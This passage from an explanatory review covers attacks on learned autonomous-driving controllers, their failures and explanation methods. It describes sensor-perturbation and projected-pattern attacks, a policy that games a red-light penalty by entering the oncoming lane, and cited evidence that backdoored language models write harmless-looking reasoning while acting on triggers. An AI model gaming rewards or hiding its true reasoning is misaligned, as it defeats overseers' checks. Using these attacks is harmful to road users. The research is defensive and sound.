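*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already used the same left turn to study an attacker that can alter every observation. Its defence, IGCARL (intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning), also trains the driving policy against an attacker that earns reward only for collisions. It penalises the policy for changing its action under attack and for choosing actions that the attacker's value estimate rates as likely to lead to a crash.

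In one example episode with an attack budget of 0.05, the four other controllers shown all crashed between steps 15 and 17, while crossing the junction. Each crashed after the effects of several attacked steps had added up.

| Collisions | No attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| SAC-Lag | 0.0% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 92.3% |
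| DARRL | 1.5% | 2.5% | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| IGCARL | 0.0% | 4.0% | 25.5% | 12.8% |

IGCARL had half as many collisions at a perturbation budget of 0.05 as at 0.03. This is odd because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so a perfect attacker should do at least as much damage to the same controller. If Fan and colleagues tested one controller at both budgets, the attacker they trained at 0.05 was weaker than it could have been, and the true worst-case collision rate there is at least about 25 percent. If they trained a separate controller for each budget, the two rates are for different defences.

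The results also do not show whether CARRL or IGCARL is better. The attackers had different limits, and even the controllers common to both studies performed differently without an attack. In attack-free episodes, DARRL collided 18.3 percent of the time in the CARRL study and 1.5 percent in the IGCARL study, while SAC collided 10.8 percent of the time in the first and never in the second. Differences in training settings or luck may therefore explain much of any gap between the defences.

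Checking a controller one observation at a time can miss its vulnerability to multi-step attacks. Fan and colleagues also measured how much each controller's action changed around five clean observations. Among the controllers other than IGCARL, the one trained with TD3 changed its action least, yet it collided in 76.5 percent of episodes under the multi-step attack at 0.05. At 0.03 it collided in 45 percent of episodes and completed only 3 percent. In the rest it did not crash but failed to finish the turn, which could also be dangerous at a busy junction.

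Attacks can also impair driving tasks other than left turns, such as adaptive cruise control, where a car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, introduces an attack that makes a hazardous situation look safer to the controller than it is. The attack significantly worsened a learned controller's performance at adaptive cruise control.

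### Patches, road surfaces and striped patterns

All of these attacks alter numbers inside the system, which is easier than altering the physical world. According to Fan and colleagues, physical attacks are costly to carry out and sensitive to environmental conditions, and they often fail in new settings.

Wei and colleagues describe two attacks that use physical changes against learned driving policies. One, by Buddareddygari and colleagues, uses a fixed visual patch to steer the victim towards a state the attacker has chosen. Because the patch stays the same, the attack uses a model of the environment to optimise the pattern for its effect over time. In the other, by Pan and colleagues, a learned attacker changes the friction and bumps of the road surface. The driving policy may receive an accurate observation and choose a normally sensible action, but the car responds differently from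 how it did in training.

The most recent full-scale evidence is about perception alone. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two slightly different views. The system finds the same feature in both images and measures how far it has shifted, the *disparity* $d$. The distance is

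$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. Suppose $f$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 0.3 metres. A car 15 metres away then has a disparity of 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour. A disparity of 25 pixels would put the car at 12 metres, and a disparity of 15 would put it at 20.

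The Florida researchers and colleagues in Japan found this weakness in several sensors, conventional depth algorithms and AI depth models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A real autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated its distance from part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The University of Florida reports no test of a learned driving policy.

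Even so, the example gives a rough idea of what a physical attacker might achieve against a learned policy. Misreading 15 metres as 20 is a change of 0.025 if 200 metres is scaled to 1, which is within the budgets tested at the left turn. But the pattern changes the measured distance of one vehicle, while the simulated attackers could change all 26 inputs at once. In the earlier linear controller with equal weights, changing one input has a twenty-sixth of the effect of changing all 26 by the same amount. A real policy might depend much more heavily on the distance of the nearest oncoming car, so the effect on it would have to be tested.

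### Failures that need no attacker

Self-play can produce bad driving without any interference. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy a real car. They trained two small policies and examined the policies' mistakes one by one. They focused mainly on the policy that drove better, a Transformer, which is a network that weighs all the objects around the car against one another.

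The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalized any car that crossed it. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes avoided the penalty by moving into that lane to drive past the light. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others happened because the test simulator defined a violation differently from the training simulator.

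The policy also learned its own rules for giving way. In 63 test scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines, the behaviour changed in only one scene. Two copies of the policy can do this safely because they follow the same rules, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car at the line to wait.

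The policy also behaved inconsistently around pedestrians. It stopped in 39 percent of 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it usually passed behind them but drove in front of them in 15 percent of scenes. The training had no specific reward for yielding to pedestrians.

These failures may not be inherent to self-play. On one set of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, the Transformer policy scored 29 out of 100 and Gigaflow scored 93. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its traffic-light reward was similar to the Transformer policy's. Its network was about ten times as large as the Transformer policy's. More explicit rewards might also help, but some rules are hard to express as a reward. For example, Sisask and colleagues had not found a general way to calculate whether a car had properly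 yielded.

More training alone can leave many failures uncorrected. *CounterPlay* tested a policy after 100 billion steps of self-play, using 1,000 highly interactive tasks with eight kinds of surrounding traffic. The policy ran out of time in 23.1 percent of cases, often because it kept waiting for a gap, and caused a collision in 3.8 percent. Another billion steps of ordinary self-play fixed only 4.9 percent of the timeouts.

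The CounterPlay method instead returns to a point before each failure and retries the task in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful retry only if no other vehicle has a new or earlier crash, checks it again with fresh random choices, and trains the policy to copy it. With the same billion steps, this fixed 45.9 percent of the timeouts. It reduced at-fault collisions to 2.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for ordinary extra training.

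A similar trade-off appears in tests by Rowe and colleagues, who trained the same camera-based planner by imitation and through a self-play teacher. In HUGSIM, a simulator made from real street scenes, the self-play version scored slightly higher overall, 38.5 against 35.7. In the most difficult scenes, with the most hostile traffic, it scored lower, 21.6 against 32.5, because it yielded and often got stuck. The imitation version tended to drive fast enough to escape the hostile cars, but when it crashed, it was moving at 5.3 metres per second on average, compared with 2.0 for the self-play version, which is about seven times the kinetic energy at equal mass.

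### Practising against hostile traffic

Peng and colleagues' adversarial cars showed that other vehicles' behaviour can make learned driving policies fail. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used hostile traffic for training as well as testing. Its method starts with a model that predicts how surrounding vehicles will move and adds a label that switches a vehicle from normal to adversarial behaviour. In each scene, the method chooses one attacker and adds a second only if the pair is predicted to do more harm. It measures an attacker's contribution by replaying the scene without that vehicle's adversarial behaviour and comparing the results.

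Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in this traffic in simulation. The average score fell slightly, from 70.2 to 67.5, and every planner did worse. Some of the planners were based on hand-written rules, so hostile traffic does not affect only neural networks. Most of the loss came from slower progress and near misses. The collision score improved slightly for two planners, including a rule-based one.

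Fine-tuning Plan-R1, an existing learned planner, against the hostile traffic raised its score on difficult nuPlan scenes from 77.5 to 80.1 and its score on a separate set of rare, highly interactive scenes from 34.9 to 40.7. Switching from normal to hostile traffic lowered its score by 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 before fine-tuning. The planner also became more cautious. In normal simulated traffic, its collision score improved from 89.2 to 93.4, while its progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6.

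The gains are modest, but the rare-scene result is useful evidence because those scenes came from a separate benchmark rather than the attacker used in training. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover every dangerous scenario or guarantee safety.

### What a simulated collision rate means on a road

A collision rate of 82 percent under attack is not an estimate of how often real cars would crash. For a single attempted attack, the chance of a crash is roughly a product of four probabilities:

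$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{false readings}) \times P(\text{wrong action}) \times P(\text{no recovery})$$

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. The left-turn simulation gives the attacker access and lets it write the false readings directly, so the first two probabilities are 1. The simulation measures the other two together, in a car with no separate emergency-braking system. If an attacker could produce suitable readings on only one attempt in a hundred, the same policy would crash the car in less than 1 percent of attempts.

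That calculation is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker can choose the location and try again. Cars of the same model may also share weights, so an attack that works on one could work on thousands. Random component failures are usually less correlated across cars.

Good results in simulation are also hard to transfer. Sisask and colleagues' policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the training varied each car's steering and acceleration response by up to 10 percent. CARLA is itself a simulator, and the policies still had perfect information about nearby vehicles, whereas a real car has to cope with hidden objects and detection errors. Rowe and colleagues' training world leaves out weather, lighting and debris, and they did not test on a real road.

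Simulation is therefore better at finding flaws than at showing that none remain. An avoidable crash reveals a weakness in the policy even if nobody yet knows how to exploit it outside the simulator. Attacks on small wheeled robots by Fan, Jiang and colleagues and by Rathbun and colleagues show that such weaknesses can persist in hardware. Evidence from full-sized cars does not yet include an attack on a learned policy. The Florida researchers did not report testing a learned policy when they attacked a vehicle's perception, and Xiaomi reported no attack on the learned policy it put on the road. A closed-track test could fill this gap by projecting a pattern onto a target vehicle and recording both the false distance and the policy's response.

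## Why a neural controller's decisions are hard to explain

Suppose a closed-track test of that kind ended in a crash. The recording would show that the policy received a false distance and then accelerated, but not whether the false distance caused the acceleration or which other readings would have the same effect. An engineer needs to know which inputs and parts of the network produced the action, so that retraining can remove the fault without creating new ones. An accident investigator needs to know what caused that one decision and what small difference would have prevented the crash. A regulator has to judge how the policy will behave in all the conditions thousands of cars will meet, and needs an explanation that someone outside the company can check.

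The network's weights are little help here because no individual weight has a meaning of its own. An investigator who has them can recompute the action exactly from the 26 inputs, but would learn only that the car accelerated because the sum came to 0.4.

### What an explanation has to cover

Researchers use *interpretability* in several senses. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, use it only for models that are transparent in themselves, such as a short list of rules. They use *explainability* for a separate method that accounts for a model's outputs afterwards, also called a *post-hoc explanation*. They add that a domain expert must be able to justify the effect of every input, since a rule can be readable and still make no sense. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) instead distinguishes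 *behavioural* interpretability, which compares a network's inputs with its outputs, from *mechanistic* interpretability, which examines the calculations in between.

Controllers are harder to explain than image classifiers because the reason for an action may lie in the future. Suppose the expected return at a left turn is 18 if the car waits and 12 if it goes. The difference of 6 could come from a 30 percent chance of a crash that forfeits 20 in later rewards, or from the certainty of standing still in the junction for about six steps and losing about 1 in reward at each. The distinction would matter a great deal to an investigator, but the policy network outputs only an acceleration. Naming the important inputs, such as the distance of the oncoming car, also does not show what the car was avoiding.

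A controller with memory may also base its decisions on past observations, so it can output different actions for identical current observations. For example, a motorcycle that was visible two seconds ago may now be hidden behind a lorry. An explanation based on the current observation alone would miss the motorcycle. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents built on language models, whose failures build up over long sequences of steps.

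### Heat maps and the claims people base on them

A *saliency map* is a controller's camera image, coloured to show which regions affect the controller's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every patch. Other methods cover up whole objects. Still others compute how the output would vary with each pixel, using the same kind of gradient as the attacks on sensor readings.

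Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing controllers. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the controller's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested, such as a claim that a controller had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

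Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the game. One was the well-known claim that controllers trained on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, learn to aim at a gap in the wall. The saliency map was bright around the gap. If the controller had learned the general idea of a gap, the bright region should have followed the gap when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the bright region faded when they moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right, so the gap's position on the screen mattered too.

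The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. When Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with fixed, falling or random numbers, the controller earned fewer points, typically because its character died early. The size of the drop depended on the replacement, but the brightness of the score hardly varied. The map therefore correctly marked the score as relevant but gave almost no indication of how changing it would affect play. The last test checked the impression that enemies close to the player were brighter than distant ones. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no such pattern, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

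These tests show how easily people can believe a plausible but unsupported explanation if nobody tests it, though they covered only controllers trained with one algorithm on two games and do not show that every saliency map misleads. One problem is that blurring produces images the game could never display. Atrey and colleagues group such changes with adversarial perturbations because both alter pixels without altering the state of the game. A network sensitive to such changes may respond strongly to a blurred patch for reasons unrelated to the object in it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by experiment.

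For a controller that receives numbers, the equivalent is a list of how much each number contributed to the action. One way to measure this is with *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected action when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. Suppose the left-turn car's average action is 0.2. Revealing only the oncoming car's distance changes it to −0.1, revealing only its speed changes it to 0.1, and revealing both changes it to −0.6. Distance contributes −0.3 if it is revealed first and −0.7 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The value for speed is −0.3, and together they account for the whole drop of 0.8. But the investigator still would not know what the car would have done if the distance had been five metres greater.

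### Copying a network into a decision tree

*Distillation* replaces the network with a simpler model that imitates it. A popular choice is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. The network controls the machine, and the program records each state and the network's action.
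2. The program trains a tree to predict those actions.
3. The tree takes over the controls. For each state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done.
4. The program adds these records to the data, trains a new tree and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The third step lets the tree learn to recover from its own mistakes.

| Task | Questions and outcomes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
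|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Anyone can read the pole-balancing tree because it contains a single test. An engineer could follow the path to any one decision in the HalfCheetah tree, but the whole tree is too large to hold in mind.

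A tree can agree with the network in most states and still be a poor account of how it decides. Suppose the left-turn network pulls out only if the nearest oncoming car is at least four seconds away. Almost all cars in the recordings travel at 10 metres per second, so they cover 40 metres in that time. A tree can therefore imitate the network with a single rule that it pulls out only if the car is at least 40 metres away. But in 2 percent of the recorded states, a car 50 metres away is approaching at 20 metres per second and will arrive in 2.5 seconds, so the tree pulls out when the network would wait.

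This tree agrees with the network in 98 percent of states but disagrees in the dangerous state, which occurs 0.6 times on average in a 30-step episode. If each occurrence fell in a different episode and caused a crash, the tree would crash in 60 percent of episodes. If the dangerous states came in runs of five, it would crash in 12 percent. The tree would also mislead an investigator, because it does not test speed.

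Bastani and colleagues constructed a more extreme case. One copy differed from the best policy in a single state and earned nothing, while another differed in every state but one and earned almost the maximum. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states where a mistake is costly. The weight is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

which is the gap between the expected return under the network's policy and the expected return after the worst action. If this gap is 20 when the fast car is approaching and 0.5 elsewhere, the dangerous 2 percent of states make up about 45 percent of the reweighted training data. The tree would then probably learn to ask about speed. In Atari Pong, this weighting produced a perfect player with about a tenth as many questions and outcomes as equal weighting. But it can only emphasise states that are in the data, and an attacker may create others.

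A copy can also have faults that the original lacks. The tree for simplified Pong played perfectly in 50 test games, but a mathematical check showed that its paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail there. Because the tree was small, Bastani and colleagues could find the bad decision and correct it by adding one question at the top.

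Successors to VIPER have extended distillation to more complicated tasks, but copies that usually agree with the network can still perform very differently from it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied networks into trees and into logistic regressions, which score each action with a weighted sum of the inputs. For a DQN controller landing a simulated spacecraft, the tree agreed with the network in 78 percent of states and the logistic regression in 73 percent. The tree earned 46 percent of the network's return, while the logistic regression earned 198 percent. The logistic regression is therefore a better controller than the network by this measure, but a poor guide to what the network does.

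Even perfect agreement can be uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man controllers that Qian and colleagues tested always chose the same action, so any copy matched it. Measuring agreement separately for each action helps. If the left-turn network waits in 20 percent of states, the tree that agrees with it 98 percent of the time matches only 90 percent of its decisions to wait. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind for logical rules extracted from controllers, including an intersection controller.

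Even a short decision tree is hard to understand if its rules use unnamed quantities. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which presents an earlier version of the ReShap method, Qian and Zhao (2026) first compressed each video frame into 16 numbers. One of the resulting rules tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. An engineer can follow the rule but cannot tell whether it concerns a ghost or a wall.

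Other researchers have focused on keeping the trees small. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) trims distilled trees step by step, while *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains trees with at most 16 outcomes directly rather than by imitating a network. Direct training avoids a problem described in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), that a distilled tree performs badly when no tree can approximate the network well.

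A tree may also strain machinery because its output jumps from one fixed value to another. In a master's seminar project, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a tree with a maximum depth of seven to imitate a pendulum-balancing network whose output varies smoothly. The tree kept the pendulum up in all 50 test episodes, but it did this by rapidly switching the direction of its push, which would wear out a real motor. They report that the pendulum swung about 0.5 radians to either side, which must be a mistake because an episode ends when the angle reaches 0.209 radians.

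### The smallest change that alters an action

An investigator often wants a *counterfactual explanation*, which identifies a change that would have led to a different decision. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds such changes by exhaustive search. The user describes each state by a few variables, such as position and destination. Starting from the state in question, the program changes one variable by one unit at a time and checks which action the controller chooses. If the action stays the same, the program adds the new state to a *robustness region* and continues searching from there. If the action changes, the program records a counterfactual and stops searching in that direction. The program never approximates the controller, so its results are exact.

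Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and deliver them. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location, and the trained controller correctly chose to pick them up. The robustness region contained just three states, which differed only in destination. A region this small makes sense, because moving the taxi or the passenger by one step should change the action. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. A half-trained controller drove north, and any change to the state altered its action. The fully trained controller drove south, and its region contained 125 of the task's 500 states.

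A small region can therefore indicate precision or fragility, and someone who knows the task has to decide which. In a simple grid world, Elashkin and Grumberg found a controller that moved towards its goal but would have turned instead if it had been one square further up. The region around that decision contained two states. The controller's average reward did not reveal this.

Exact search is impractical for the left turn because even if each of the 26 inputs had only 20 possible values, there would be about 10<sup>34</sup> combinations. Elashkin and Grumberg have a shorter version that stops once it has found the nearest counterfactuals, but it also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Their distance measure adds up the changes to all the variables, whereas the perturbation budgets in most attacks apply to each input separately. A decision whose nearest counterfactual is ten units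 away may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who can shift every input by one unit, for a total change of 26 units.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Trees and counterfactuals describe what a controller does but not how the network computes it. The most complete studies of that computation concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network with memory that had learned to play well by trial and error. They examined whether it planned ahead without having been given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

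The researchers first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Their predictions were far better than those of probes given only the board. Together the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before its first move.

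A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The player took the long route in up to 98.8 percent of trials. Edits to a box's planned route worked in up to 80.6 percent of trials. Random edits of similar size at the same place in the network worked in 28 percent of trials for the player and 4 percent for the box.

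In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that a similar network stores its plan in a form that can be read without a probe. Its memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each the size of the board. In many of them, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. Some channels hold moves for the distant future, which allows two boxes to cross the same square at different times. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the rate of solved puzzles by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

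They also worked out how the network extends a path from square to square and abandons one that runs into a wall. By multiplying the weights responsible by 1.4, they got a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. An explanation that lets researchers predict the effect of such a change is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible heat map.

This success may be hard to repeat with a driving controller. Sokoban has no hidden information or chance events, and the memory of these networks is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look. A left-turn controller's 256 hidden units have no such layout. Even in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

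### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models produce an explanation in words. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images, writes a short account of what is happening and what the car should do, and then outputs a trajectory. Its training includes a reinforcement-learning stage that rewards good reasoning and consistency between the reasoning and the trajectory. A sentence saying that the car is slowing for a pedestrian is much easier to read than a decision tree with thousands of questions, but it explains the decision only if the pedestrian is why the car slows. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some designs produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual information without making the trajectory depend on the text.

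Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models whose written reasoning feeds into the trajectory. They kept the images the same and changed what the model had written, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the road was clear. Any change of wording can shift a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. The remaining effect was small compared with that of blanking out the cameras. They also erased from the images the object that a model had named as its reason, and checked whether both the text and the trajectory changed. Overall, the stated reasons were only weakly connected to the driving.

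If the text wrongly says the road is clear and the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should ignore the text. But an investigator could not then rely on the text to find out why the car stopped.

Rewarding consistency during training may not solve this. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model reaches its decision. On 200 driving scenes, they compared an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted a better trajectory even when a human judge found its reasoning equal or worse.

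Foutter and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether each step of the reasoning fits the scene, the previous step and the final trajectory, and used the results as a reward. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4 percent compared with existing consistency training. It also made the planner 1.6 times as responsive to changes in rare, artificially created scenes. They acknowledge that a model could pass all these checks and still compute its trajectory without using the text. Testing for this requires changing the text and observing the result, as Manalu and colleagues did.

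### Simple controllers from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a widely cited 2019 paper that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. A post-hoc explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the original model, so any such explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users cannot tell where. The tree that ignores speed is an example. Rudin also disputed the common belief that accurate models must be opaque. She argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one.

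The usual objection to simple models is that they perform worse or cannot handle complicated inputs. Bruninx and colleagues measured the loss in performance for a controller that adjusts the output of an offshore wind farm to help balance the Belgian grid. They trained a neural network with only five inputs using SAC, then distilled it into a sum of separate effects, each of which an engineer can plot as a curve or a coloured grid. The table gives average costs per megawatt of capacity and 15-minute period, from simulations based on real data.

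| Controller | Cost in euros | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | – |
| Simple price rule, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree, three questions deep | 0.75 | 77% |
| Sum of 7 effects, approved by experts | 0.58 | 82% |
| Sum of 15 effects | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural network | 0.21 | 93% |

The version with 7 effects costs almost three times as much to run as the network, but it still removes most of the original cost. Reading the version with 15 effects also exposed a flaw. If the farm had produced too much earlier in the period, the controller tended to raise output further, even when the surplus came from a bad forecast and the grid did not need the power. The experts replaced that effect with one that applied only when the farm was deliberately holding back its output. They could not have made such a precise correction by changing the network's weights.

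Rudin's argument is therefore fairly strong for a planner that receives a short list of distances and speeds. It is weaker for a network that works from camera images, where a readable rule would have to refer to millions of pixels or to features without names. A manufacturer could use a neural network for perception and a readable policy for decisions, but the policy would still act on any false distances the network produced. Readability also does not make a controller robust. The rule "go if the car is at least 40 metres away" is easy to understand, but an attacker can defeat it by adding one metre to a reading of 39.5 metres.

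### Whether explanations make attacks harder

Explanations can help defenders find weaknesses. The grid-world search exposed a decision that depended on a single square. Engineers could repair such cases before an attacker found them, but they would need to run a new search after each repair.

Backdoors are harder to find because most explanation methods start from recorded situations. A saliency map might highlight a trigger patch, but only in an image that contains the patch. If engineers distil a poisoned network into a decision tree using recordings without the trigger, the tree will probably have no rule for it. Replacing the car's network with that tree would probably remove the backdoor, but using the tree only to explain the network would leave the backdoor in place and give the engineers false confidence. Studying the network's internal activity does not, in principle, require a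 recorded trigger, but a backdoor could be hidden in a part that nobody has explained, such as the 21 unlabelled Sokoban channels.

A dishonest supplier could also manipulate the explanation, most simply by choosing which states go into the recordings used to build a decision tree. A supplier could also train a network to respond harmlessly to blurred or partly masked images, which occur when someone makes a saliency map but rarely on the road. Written reasoning can be manipulated too. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites evidence that poisoned language models can act on a backdoor while writing reasoning that looks harmless. A regulator should therefore choose the test situations and run the explanation software independently, with access to the exact network installed in the car.

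Accurate explanations are also useful to attackers. A minimal counterfactual lists the smallest input changes that alter the controller's action, which is what someone attacking the car's sensors is looking for. Shapley values would show which of the 26 inputs to falsify first. A manufacturer could limit detailed explanations to auditors and investigators, but this would slow but not stop an attacker who can query the controller, because STACHE's search needs only the controller's outputs.

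## Training controllers to withstand attack

Engineers who find a weakness in a controller through an explanation or an attack usually try to remove it by retraining. In the left-turn example, the car should keep waiting even if an attacker shifts the oncoming car's reported distance by a few metres. Researchers have tried showing the controller falsified observations, penalising it for changing its action in response, training it against an attacker that also learns, and training it on an estimate of the worst case.

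### Falsified observations in training

The oldest method comes from image classification. At some or all training steps, the program computes an attack on the current observation, gives the controller the altered version, and updates the weights as usual. Behzadan and Munir's variant for DQN periodically adds altered observations to the stored experience that the network learns from. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), this variant picks alterations that maximise the error in the network's value estimates.

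In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of training and found that it often did more harm than good. After training with attacks on half of the steps, the Hopper robot's average return without an attack was 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. A Pong controller trained this way scored 10 in normal play instead of a perfect 21, and it still lost every point under attack.

One likely reason is that a reinforcement-learning controller gathers its own training data. An image classifier trains on the same photographs however badly it performs, but a robot that keeps falling over in the first second gets no experience of walking. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes how attacks that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while attacks that are too weak add little robustness. The early experiments may have had both problems. For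 PPO, the training attack was designed only to lower the value estimate, so it could disrupt learning without preparing the controller for a better attack.

### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues' own method leaves the robot's observations alone while it practises, and adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises. They called the PPO version SA-PPO, for "state-adversarial". Its loss is

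$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu_\theta(\hat{s}) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu_\theta(\hat{s}) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the average action of a network with weights $\theta$, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random variation in its actions, $B(s)$ is the set of observations within the perturbation budget, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the left-turn car's action has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the worst permitted observation shifts the average action by 0.2, that state adds 2 to the penalty before we multiply by $\kappa$. A shift of 0.05 adds only 0.125.

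The penalty follows from Zhang and colleagues' bound on how much an attacker can reduce the return. The program runs the maximal-action-difference attack on each recorded observation, then adjusts the weights to reduce the largest shift it found in the controller's action while still raising the return. It can also use a calculated upper limit on the shift instead of running the attack. The DQN version, SA-DQN, penalises the network when a permitted observation could raise another action's estimated value above, or to within a small margin of, that of the original best action.

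Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average return without an attack and under the strongest attack that Zhang and colleagues tried. The penalised PPO controllers used the search, and the penalised DQN controllers used the upper limit. For the Atari games, the budget was 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store.

| Algorithm and task | Ordinary training | Attacks on half of training | Penalty |
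|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| DQN, Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| DQN, BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

These were large improvements, and the penalised Humanoid controller did better than the ordinary one even without an attack. But the protection varied by attack. The maximal-action-difference attack reduced the penalised Hopper controller's return only to 2,997, while an attacker with its own Q-function reduced it to 1,403. This is probably because the penalty trains the controller to limit the same change in action that the maximal-action-difference attack maximises.

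### Learning against the worst case

Smoothness does not fix weaknesses in the policy itself, so in 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA). This method trains an attacker against the frozen controller, then freezes the attacker and trains the controller on observations the attacker has falsified, and repeats the cycle. Zhang and colleagues also gave the controller a memory. CARRL, the left-turn defence, alternates training in the same way.

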